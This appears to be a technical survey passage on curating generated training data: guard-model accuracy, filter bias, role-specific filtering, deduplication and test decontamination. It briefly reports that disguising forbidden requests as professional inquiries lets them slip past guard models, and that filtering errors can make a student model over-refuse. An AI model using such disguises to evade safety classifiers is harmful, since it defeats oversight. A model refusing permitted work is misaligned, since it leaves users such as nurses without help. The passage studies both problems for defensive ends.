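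Developers who use a moderation service don't choose its categories. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took rules from 17 regulatory documents on AI and generated requests and answers that follow or break them, in 12 languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught at most 1% of the violations. It probably has no category for many of these rules, some of which concern how organisations develop and deploy AI. On six existing multilingual tests, its average F1 score was 0.57.

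### Guard models and written policies

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Some guards have a built-in list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 4 applies its list automatically, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to override the model's normal prompt to test it on the rules of the social network Bluesky.

Other guards apply a policy that the developer writes. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard with 3 billion parameters that receives an instruction on context and strictness, a yes/no question and the text to check. The question might be whether a response promotes violence. A program then compares the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no":

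s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

If the score for "yes" is higher by 1, s is 0.73, so the default threshold of 0.5 would flag the text but a threshold of 0.8 would not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes far more compute per record. On a test with unfamiliar categories of harm, it had an F1 score of 94.1, compared with 91.3 for Shieldstral.

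A guard like this has to answer the specific question asked rather than flag any unpleasant text. Calvi and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs that combine one text with two questions. For example, a plan to set a house on fire while people sleep gets "yes" for physical violence and "no" for a closely related category. After training on public safety data alone, the model found 46% of the violations in a validation set with unfamiliar categories. Adding the generated pairs raised this to 95%, but precision fell from 91% to 76%.

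Checking a post against a policy with many rules takes many questions. In the Bluesky test, Shieldstral answered ten questions about each post, and a post counted as safe only if every score was below 0.5. False alarms therefore add up. If each question wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and the errors are independent, ten questions together will wrongly flag almost 10% of them.

Developers also set thresholds by the type of text. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses a middle category for controversial cases, which count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

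Guards share some of the errors of word lists. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports false alarms for "coke" meaning the drink and for "kill the lights". Its guard treats a rude answer as safe if it doesn't help anyone do harm, so a developer who wants to remove insults would also need a toxicity classifier.

### How accurate current guards are

Lenin and colleagues combined their results with scores that other teams had published for open guards. The table gives F1 scores for a selection, including PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard built for 17 languages. The HaloGuard row covers three models, one for each column of scores.

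| Guard | Parameters (billions) | English prompts | English responses | Responses in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard (2026) | 0.8 each | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Shieldstral (2026) | 3 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | 20 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) | 4 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (2025) | 7 | 87.0 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 53.4 |

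The multilingual scores for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard come from a slightly different set of records, so small gaps in that column mean little. HaloGuard's lead on responses also needs caution because its developers studied the errors of earlier versions on these same benchmarks and generated extra training data to correct them. Before that step, its response scores were 72.8 in English and 64.9 across the 17 languages.

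An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. Across six English benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. With the same model and thresholds, it missed 30.1% and wrongly flagged 4.9% on WildGuardTest, but missed 7.9% and wrongly flagged 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, two of the six benchmarks. A developer therefore can't predict the balance between these errors on a new corpus without labelling some of it.

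Some of these errors are in the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors in both groups. They used their own policy as the standard, which favours their guard.

Accuracy also varies by language. The multilingual HaloGuard missed 4.6% of unsafe responses in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. It also wrongly flagged safe responses more often in Thai and Hindi than in English, so a different threshold wouldn't fix the problem.

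The *BabelSafe* tests were much harder. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues disguised forbidden requests as routine professional inquiries, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 4%, Llama Guard 4 caught 16% and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72%. Only gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each request, which probably explains much of the gap, although it is also larger and reasons before answering. Even with the rule, it caught only 44% of the unsafe answers, which the researchers had designed as borderline cases.

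### Base rates

Most generated dialogues are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of 100,000 dialogues are offensive, and that a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The filter catches 450 of the 500 offensive dialogues. It also wrongly flags 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless ones, so only 18% of the 2,440 flagged dialogues are offensive.

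Deleting everything flagged would reduce the offensive share from 0.5% to about 0.05%, but would also remove 2% of the good dialogues. Losing good dialogues may be acceptable when a replacement costs about a cent, as in Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline. This many false positives is less acceptable if people have to read the flagged dialogues, since four out of five would be harmless.

Real guards can produce more false alarms than this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for its smaller model. In the same corpus, those rates would mean about 4,280 false alarms and 450 correct detections. But benchmarks contain many borderline cases, so the false-positive rate for ordinary dialogues would probably be lower.

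A second check can save many of the harmless dialogues that the first filter flagged. Suppose a slower guard reviews only the 2,440 flagged dialogues out of 100,000, and correctly classifies 95% of both the offensive and the harmless ones. The developer would then delete about 428 offensive dialogues and 100 harmless ones. The second guard couldn't find the 50 offensive dialogues that the first filter missed, and it would let another 22 through. The 95% is optimistic, because filters tend to make errors on the same texts.

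### Whose text the filters remove

False alarms tend to cluster in certain kinds of text. The best-known case is C4, a large corpus of web pages. Its makers removed every page containing a word from a list first written to filter a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a program to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

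In a large sample of the removed pages, only 31% were mainly sexual, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The researchers read some of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the C4 list again on web pages from August 2024, along with six other filters, and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For women and men from post-colonial countries, the figures were 3% and 1.6%. One classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, while Perspective removed 0.13% and 0.11% of them, respectively.

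Not all of these gaps come from false alarms. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but not among Western women in the corpus as a whole. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered pages gets less text about women.

Uneven filtering is easier to detect in a template pipeline than in web text, because the developer knows which persona, topic and language went into each prompt and can compare removal rates across these groups. If a filter removes 2% of all dialogues but 30% of those with nurses, it is probably reacting to medical vocabulary. These filters also often miss social bias in polite text, which comparing removal rates wouldn't reveal.

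### Rules for each part of a record

A model trained on web text learns to predict all of it, so a filter can reasonably judge a page as a whole. But the parts of a supervision record have different roles. A record that teaches refusal has to contain a harmful request, and a rejected answer may be offensive on purpose. A filter that judges whole records would remove these examples, which teach the model about safety.

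*Two to Tango* (2026) argues that harmful answers should never be targets for imitation. It accepts them in three other roles: training a model to recognise unsafe text, pushing the student away from such answers, and testing. The right filter for each part of a record therefore depends on how that part enters the training loss:

| Part of the record | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| User's message, left out of the loss | Keep a harmful request if the answer handles it safely |
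| Answer to imitate, or chosen answer | Apply the strictest filter |
| Rejected answer | Allow offensive text, but check the labels and the chosen answer |
| Faulty first attempt | Keep it only if the student won't imitate it |

Some material, such as sexual content involving children, must be removed whatever its role in the dataset. Filtering rules that depend on role hold only for the intended use. If another developer merges all the answers into one file for ordinary fine-tuning, the rejected answers become examples to imitate. Labels for each part should therefore stay with the data.

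Checking only the assistant's answers, as Cooray and colleagues did, suits customer service, where a student model has to learn to respond calmly to abusive customers. But a guard model usually needs the user's message as context, since "Sure, here is the recipe" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. Given that context, the guard model may classify the request instead of the answer.

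Lenin and colleagues tested their guard on 332 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to the same prompt. The first version flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one, which suggests that its decisions depended on the shared prompt. As a filter for refusal data, it would delete many good refusals along with the harmful answers. This happened because 97.8% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well without using the answer. The team added matched pairs to the training data to correct this.

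A developer can use Shieldstral to check separately whether an answer is harmful and whether the assistant refuses. Both checks are useful because an answer can open with a refusal and then give harmful instructions anyway.

False alarms can also teach a student model to refuse too much. Suppose a corpus contains 500 helpful answers and 500 refusals about drug overdoses, and a filter wrongly removes 200 of the helpful answers, all harmless, and none of the refusals. Refusals then rise from 50% to 62.5% of the corpus, which would make the student less useful to a nurse.

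### Effects on the trained model

Removing toxic text doesn't always produce a less toxic model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on one test, scored from 0 to 100.

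| Later treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Including toxic text from 4chan in the training data made the untreated model worse, but it made later treatment more effective. That treatment was either further training or steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it writes. The researchers think a model that has seen more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so training or steering can suppress it with less damage. The benefit shrank when 4chan's share of the data rose much above 10%.

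This evidence is about pretraining small models, and it does not justify leaving insults in the answers that a student model learns to imitate.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It estimates how much individual tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models and up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. The method worked in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Because it suppresses selected tokens instead of deleting whole records, the result doesn't show that an ordinary filter would do as well.

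The effect of filtering also depends on the type of content. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text about biological threats can keep that knowledge out of a model even when someone later tries to retrain it. Filtering hasn't given similarly lasting protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, probably because a model can put together an insult from ordinary language but can't easily reconstruct specialised knowledge.

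Developers can also rewrite unsafe text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model to turn such text into explanations of its risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. Many developers still filter unsafe text and then add safety training. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the first stage, later training a separate model on safety data, and merging that model's behaviour into the final one.

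Inoffensive supervision data can still make a student model more toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Mistral model on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised the average and maximum toxicity of its responses to harmful prompts. One fine-tuned model refused a request on one attempt and made racist comments about international students on another. A content filter would not prevent this, because the training records contain little to flag.

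*Follow the Gradient* (2026) looks for such records by their effect on training. It compares the gradient of each example in Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 fine-tuning records, with the gradients of known unsafe answers, and removes the most similar 20%. Other students are trained after a judge removes 20% of the records based on their content, or after 20% are removed at random. Random removal is a useful control for any filter because it separates the effect of removing particular records from the effect of training on fewer.

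## Removing near-duplicates

A record can pass every check for privacy and offensive content and still add nothing because the corpus already contains it. Duplicates arise when a program fills a template twice from the same seed, when a generator gives almost the same answer to different prompts, or when a developer merges public datasets that share a source. Identical copies are easy to find, but to find near-duplicates a program needs a measure of similarity and a threshold above which it deletes one of the two records.

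### What copies do to a model

Each copy of a record adds to the training loss, so a record that appears 50 times influences the student about 50 times as much as one that appears once, whether or not its answer is good.

Copies also make memorisation more likely. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut the text that models reproduced word for word to about a tenth, according to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same 1.5-billion-parameter models more closely and reported that, among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original web text, the model trained on deduplicated text memorised 1.2%, while the model trained on everything memorised 3.6%. Deduplication didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, possibly because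 it had missed some near-duplicates. A small part of a web corpus accounts for a very large number of copies, as *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) explains, so these passages most need removing. Fine-tuning carries the same risk, since the invented drug names that researchers planted in medical records leaked most at 64 copies.

Near-duplicates can make a passage almost as easy to detect in a model's training data as exact copies do. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of a passage in the training data and tested whether an attacker could tell that the model had seen it. The attack's AUC was 0.90 when the copies were identical and 0.87 when each version had four tokens replaced. A filter that looks for identical runs of 50 tokens misses such copies if the replacements are spread evenly.

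Duplicates also make a corpus look larger than it is. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well fine-tuning will work, uses the share of near-duplicate pairs among all possible pairs as a warning sign. This share can be low even when most records are redundant. If 1,000 records consist of 100 texts that each appear ten times, 90% of the records are redundant, but only 0.9% of the possible pairs (4,500 of 499,500) are duplicates.

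Finally, a copy of a test question in the training data raises the student's test score without making it more capable.

### Exact copies

To find identical records, a program calculates a hash of each one, which is a short code that depends on every character. Identical texts always have the same hash, and with a function such as SHA-256 different texts practically never do. The program reads the corpus once, keeps a list of the hashes and drops any record whose hash is already on it. A single extra comma changes the hash completely, so programs usually standardise spacing and similar details before hashing.

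The developer has to decide which parts of a record to hash. CuratorKIT, the open-source pipeline from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, hashes the instruction and the answer for a dialogue, and adds both candidate answers for a preference pair, so it keeps two records that have the same question but different answers. Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues, was stricter and also removed records that had the same input but different outputs, since at least one of the outputs might be wrong. That rule suits classification, but in a set of poems it would delete different good poems written for the same prompt.

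Near-duplicate filters can delete useful training records from conversations. A pipeline might save a ten-turn conversation as ten records, each containing everything up to that turn. These records hold 55 turns, only ten of them distinct. When Schelpe applied this pattern to 5,000 real WildChat conversations, about 80% of the bytes were repeats. Exact hashing keeps all ten records because no two are identical, but a near-duplicate filter might delete several, since the ninth record contains about nine tenths of the tenth. If the student trains only on the last answer in each record, every record has a different target and all ten should stay. The filter can avoid deleting them by comparing only the text that the student learns to write.

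### Words in the same order

Self-Instruct compared every new instruction with all those already in its pool and kept it only if each comparison gave a ROUGE-L score below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

L is the number of words in that series, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. "Write a short poem about a lighthouse" and "Write a short poem about a divorce" have seven words each and share six, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86, and the rule rejects the second instruction. "Compose some verse on a lighthouse" shares only "a lighthouse" with the first instruction, so its score is 4/13, or 0.31. The rule accepts this instruction although it asks for almost the same thing as the first.

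*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still uses this method to filter mathematics problems that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning, removing any whose ROUGE-L similarity to earlier problems exceeds a limit. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of records. Self-Instruct's 52,445 instructions form about 1.4 billion pairs, and ten million records would form 50 trillion.

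### MinHash and banding

MinHash avoids most of those comparisons. It estimates Jaccard similarity, the share of fragments that two records have in common, from a short signature:

1. The program cuts each record into overlapping fragments, such as every run of seven characters.
2. A hash function assigns each fragment a number that looks random but is always the same for that fragment. The program keeps only the smallest number in the record.
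3. It repeats this with other hash functions, for example 100 in all, which gives a signature of 100 numbers.
4. It divides the signature into b bands of r numbers. Two records become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band.
5. It calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and deletes one record if the result reaches the threshold.

The method works because, among all the fragments found in either record, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two records have the same minimum only if that fragment is one they share, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity, s. All r numbers in a band match with probability sʳ, and the probability that at least one of the b bands matches is:

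P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five numbers, this gives:

| Jaccard similarity | Probability of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

The program groups records by the contents of each band, so it doesn't compare most of the dissimilar pairs. Larger bands make the curve rise at a higher similarity, and CuratorKIT automatically chooses band sizes to suit its threshold.

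Some pipelines delete candidates without the exact check, which saves time but removes some records below the threshold. Reflection's team used the check when it selected training tasks for its open model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the check can't recover duplicates that never became candidates. For the much larger pretraining corpus, the team replaced the exact check with edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Unlike Jaccard similarity, edit distance accounts for the order of the text. When two documents matched, the program kept the one from the preferred source or with the higher quality, which is also a sensible rule for generated records.

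### Comparing meanings

"My parcel arrived broken and I want my money back" and "The package was damaged when it came, so please refund me" don't have a single word in common. Finding such pairs takes embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

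In *Fine-T2I*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method on 44.8 million generated prompts for image models. A small model turned each prompt into 384 numbers, and two prompts counted as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8. This left 5.56 million prompts, or 12%.

Checking every pair of prompts would have taken about 10¹⁵ comparisons, so the researchers divided the prompts into 128 groups, removed duplicates within each group, and then ran another pass across the groups. If the groups are the same size, checking pairs only within them cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 128. How many duplicates the first pass finds depends on the grouping. If a clustering algorithm puts similar embeddings together, most duplicates fall into the same group, and the second pass only has to find those near the borders between clusters. If the groups are random, only one duplicate pair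 in 128 falls into the same group.

Researchers often run a method that needs less compute before comparing embeddings. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) started with about 155,000 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. After removing unsuitable claims, they ran MinHash and then compared embeddings, because MinHash doesn't recognise paraphrases. They went through the claims in order and removed any that had a similarity of 0.70 or more to a claim they had already kept.

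### The template problem

When records share template text, the length of the template can mostly determine whether deduplication removes a good record. Suppose two customer-service records, one about changing a flight and the other about a lost suitcase, share 90 fragments of template and have 10 fragments each of their own. Their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, so a threshold of 0.8 removes one of them and a threshold of 0.85 keeps both. Stripping the template first reduces their similarity to 0.

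Now suppose both customers want to change a flight but say so in different words. The similarity is again 0.82 with the template and 0 without it. Stripping the template prevents the false match but doesn't help find the paraphrase, so a developer who wants to remove both kinds of duplicate also needs embeddings. The developer should strip the template before computing those too, because the shared text is likely to make unrelated records' embeddings more similar.

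A script can strip only the text that the template contributed. Generators also have their own sentence patterns, and their records often differ only in a few important details. Ma and colleagues chose embeddings over MinHash because they expected MinHash to delete similarly worded prompts for different pictures. Embeddings can make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale. "Cancel my flight" and "Don't cancel my flight" are likely to have similar embeddings, although the right answers are opposites.

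### Overused phrases

Thousands of records can differ overall and still share a stock phrase. Banerjee and colleagues noticed that their generator tended to reuse a few patterns, whatever persona it received. They removed every record that contained a 5-gram (a run of five words) found in more than 5% of the generated records, and every record that repeated a 5-gram more than twice.

This filter removed many helpfulness conversations but few summarisation posts, possibly because the prompt for the posts specified varied openings and a subject from the persona's own life.

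The 5% limit creates a sharp cut-off. If it applied to all 214,528 conversations that the generator first produced, the program would delete about 12,900 records for a phrase found in 6% of them, including the first record with the phrase, but none for a phrase found in 4.9%. Deleting only enough records to bring a phrase down to 5% would keep more of the data, though the program would then need a way to choose which ones to delete.

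The paper includes one conversation that the filter kept and one that it removed. Both begin "I've been thinking a lot about", so this opening can't explain the removal. A more likely cause is the assistant's stock phrase "I'd be happy to help with that", which also appears in the removed conversation. The example shows that the filter depends only loosely on content, since the removed conversation is about politics and the kept one is about digital platforms.

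The rule on repetition within a record is strict by the standards of web text. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) lists filters that allow at most 15% of a document's characters to be in repeated 5-grams, or 8% in a stricter version. If a 300-word record uses one five-word phrase four times, the phrase makes up about 7% of the text. The record passes both limits but fails Banerjee and colleagues' rule.

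Repeated sentence patterns can also reveal the label. In generated safety data, harmless requests are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a student model can learn to classify requests by their grammar instead of their danger. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, removed records whose labels a simple classifier could predict with confidence from word counts alone. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 records per language. A pairwise comparison would miss much of this repetition because two commands can have the same form but few words in common. However, some records are easy to classify for legitimate reasons, and the student may need them too.

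### Why thresholds differ

The table compares the thresholds that several pipelines use. A dash means that the source gives no separate threshold for test data.

| Pipeline | Measure | Within the training data | Against test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, training tasks | Jaccard, runs of 7 characters | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, default | Jaccard, runs of 3 characters | 0.85 | – |
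| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, example settings | Cosine | 0.92 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Cosine | 0.80 | – |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues | Jaccard | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues | Cosine | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | ROUGE-L | 0.70 | – |

These numbers aren't on one scale. Even Jaccard thresholds aren't directly comparable if they use fragments of different lengths. Suppose ten six-letter words are changed in a record with 1,000 distinct fragments. With three-character fragments, each change alters eight fragments, so the similarity to the original is 920/1,080, or 0.85. With seven-character fragments, each change alters 12, and the similarity is 880/1,120, or 0.79. Cosine similarities likewise depend on the embedding model, so a developer who switches models has to choose the threshold again.

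The harm done by a wrong deletion also matters. Reflection's team had reduced several million tasks to nearly one million hard ones, many of which needed a working software environment and a reliable test. Two such tasks might share a long description and differ in one requirement, so a threshold of 0.95 protects tasks that took a lot of work to produce. Ma and colleagues had tens of millions of easily produced prompts and wanted a varied selection, so they could delete many that were not true duplicates without losing much.

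Reflection's team lowered its threshold for comparisons with test data to catch more possible leaks, while Roy Dipta and colleagues raised their embedding threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 to preserve the distribution of the held-out data. The higher threshold keeps training claims on the same subjects as the test, but it would also keep a paraphrase of a test claim with a similarity of 0.85. Reflection's approach is safer for a test meant to measure how a student handles new material.

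A similarity threshold chosen from labelled pairs is better than one copied from another project. A developer can have people read 100 pairs in each band of similarity and set the threshold where most pairs are true duplicates.

### Repeated meanings and larger models

Whether two records are duplicates also depends on the student model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) made altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages, such as translations into Chinese, French or German, and calculated the gradient of each version. If a page and its translation have similar gradients, training on both is much like training twice on one of them.

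In small models, a page's gradient was often no closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated English page, because language affected the gradient more than content did. The gradients of a page and its translation were more similar in more capable models. They also grew more similar during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps. A translated record can therefore be a near-duplicate for a strong student model but not for a weak one.

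Larger students also tend to train on more data, which contains more documents that repeat the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web pages from a corpus that had already been through ordinary deduplication. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows, and in samples of up to about a million pages they did so at a predictable rate. Above ten million pages, the distances shrank much faster than predicted. In a corpus of 44 million generated documents, this faster shrinking began at a sample size about one-tenth as large.

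The researchers describe the effect on training with a formula for the effective number of records:

n_eff = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

Here n is the number of records, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the gradients of texts with the same meaning agree. Suppose a developer generates a million records with 100,000 distinct meanings. These are equivalent to 500,000 independent records for a weak student with ρ at 0.1, but only 100,000 for a strong student with ρ at 0.9. The effective number of records cannot exceed K/ρ, so generating more versions of the same requests soon stops helping the stronger student.

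To test the consequences, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on pages drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. These models were too small to recognise duplicates in meaning, so they used exact copies as a worst case. A small pool did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew rapidly with model size. A developer who tests a repetitive corpus on a small model could therefore miss the harm it would do to a larger one. The larger models also trained for longer and saw each page more often, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of repetition.

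K is unknown for a real corpus, but a sample of embeddings gives an estimate. The program first finds the share of records that have a duplicate in the sample:

q = (M − m₀) / (m₊ − m₀)

M is the average similarity of each record to its nearest neighbour, m₀ is the average for a sample without duplicates, and m₊ is the typical similarity of a duplicate pair. For a sample of N records, K is then about (N − 1) / [−ln(1 − q)]. For example, if M is 0.75 for 10,001 records, m₀ is 0.70 and m₊ is 0.95, then q is 0.2 and K is about 45,000. In the researchers' own runs, predictions of the models' loss had an average error of 0.90% using this estimate and 0.77% using the true pool size. But the duplicates in those runs were exact copies, so m₊ was 1. For paraphrases, a developer has to measure m₊ on known paraphrase pairs.

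All of this evidence comes from pretraining, and no model in the study was fine-tuned on dialogues or preference pairs. The gradient results still suggest that removing only word-for-word copies becomes less adequate as student models improve.

### Test questions in the training data

Removing test questions from training data, or decontamination, uses similar tools but measures containment instead of Jaccard similarity. Containment is the share of the question's fragments that the document includes. If a test question of 50 fragments appears in full inside a training document of 5,000, containment is 100% but Jaccard similarity is only 0.01. For Beam's pretraining data, Reflection's team removed any document that contained at least 30% of a test item's 13-grams (runs of 13 tokens).

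*Tmax* (2026), a project that trains agents for command-line work, flags a task description if it shares a single 13-gram with a test task. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and dropped a record if it contained at least half of them. It removed 4,187 records, including borderline cases, from a mixture of about nine million.

These rules catch copied wording but miss problems restated in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and later training data, and 1% of its pretraining data, for records with the same meaning as test questions. They embedded the records and questions and had a judge examine the closest matches. Every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of problems from the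 programming site CodeForces, which are harder.

The researchers then applied several developers' decontamination methods to the pairs they had found. A search for shared 13-grams removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

A training record also counted as a match if it posed a more general problem that includes the test question. Any large collection of code will contain a function that flattens a nested list, so a match with an MBPP question about this is little evidence of a leak. Such a match still makes the test a poor measure of how the model handles unfamiliar problems. The search also found that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

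Embeddings alone aren't enough to decide which records to remove. Among sampled matches with a cosine similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were true duplicates, so deleting every match would remove many harmless records. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined embeddings with a judge, which separated copies, paraphrases and leaked answers or methods from records that only had a similar style. This process removed 20,671 records, about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6% of the questions in 30 tests.

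### Later runs and held-out records

A corpus usually grows over several runs, and a program that compares records only within each run will miss copies of records from earlier runs. Reflection checked new tasks against a shared register of earlier training and test samples. CuratorKIT can save its embeddings on disk and compare each new batch with them, so a record accepted in March won't enter again in June. The saved embeddings are useful only while the embedding model stays the same.

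Developers often hold back some generated records to test the student. CuratorKIT can shuffle the accepted records and split them, for example into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. This is unsafe if some records are related, because they can end up in both the training and test sets. If a generator wrote five records from every seed, the chance that a test record has at least one of the other four from its seed in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Assigning each seed to a single set before generation prevents this. Records saved from different turns of one conversation also need to stay in the same set, as do an answer and its revision.

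Test scores may overstate what a student model has learned even when the training set contains no near-duplicates of the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues divided MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one of them. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It hardly changed on a related test, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3's score there was close to chance. In another experiment, they added reworded MuSR puzzles to the training data at a rate of four in 10,000, their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Scores on unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points.

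The student had apparently learned how this kind of puzzle works. Records from a single template are at least as uniform as a benchmark, so a held-out tenth of them mainly measures how well the student has learned the template. To test whether it has learned more, a developer can hold out entire templates or use questions people wrote independently.

### Repetition on purpose

Developers also repeat data deliberately. The Rufus-Air team trained for three epochs, or complete passes, over its nine million examples. It then continued from a version saved after the scores had levelled off but before training ended. Each extra epoch repeats every record once, including accidental copies, so a record that appears 64 times in the data enters training 192 times over three epochs.

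Keeping exactly one copy of everything isn't always best either. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared several methods on educational web pages. Removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash lowered the average score on eight tests slightly, from 51.89 to 51.51. A method that removed repeated passages but kept a varying number of copies reached 52.92, and also did better than keeping one copy of each passage. Frequent repetition on the web can be a sign that a passage is useful, though these differences are small and come from pretraining.

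In a generated corpus, frequency is a weaker sign of value, because a phrase may be common only because the generator is biased towards it. A developer who wants more weight on a rare skill, such as recovering from a failed tool call, can remove accidental copies, then repeat chosen records a set number of times. Records that may contain a real person's details are poor candidates for repetition, which makes a model more likely to memorise them.

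## Checking a sample by hand

Some faulty records get through every filter, and the filters' counts don't show how many. To estimate the number, people read a random sample and assume that the rest of the corpus has about the same share of faults. If 6 of 200 records are faulty, the best estimate for a corpus of 100,000 is 3%, or 3,000 records. Auditing a sample does little to clean the corpus, because deleting those six records would leave nearly all the faulty ones in place.

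People can read a small corpus in full. For *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), five doctoral students checked 5,910 generated outlines of mathematics tutoring sessions before a model turned them into dialogues. They removed 451 (7.6%), working about 20 hours each at $0.30 per outline. At that pace, about one outline a minute, checking 100,000 outlines would take roughly 1,700 hours. Finished dialogues take longer to read.

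### Drawing the sample

A program should pick the records at random after all the filters have run. The first 200 rows of a file may not be representative, since the file may be sorted by template or date. *MisleadQA* (2026), a set of test questions with misleading context, fixed its sample of 150 items before anyone read them. It also recorded the list of items and the random seed, so others can check that nobody replaced an awkward item with a better one.

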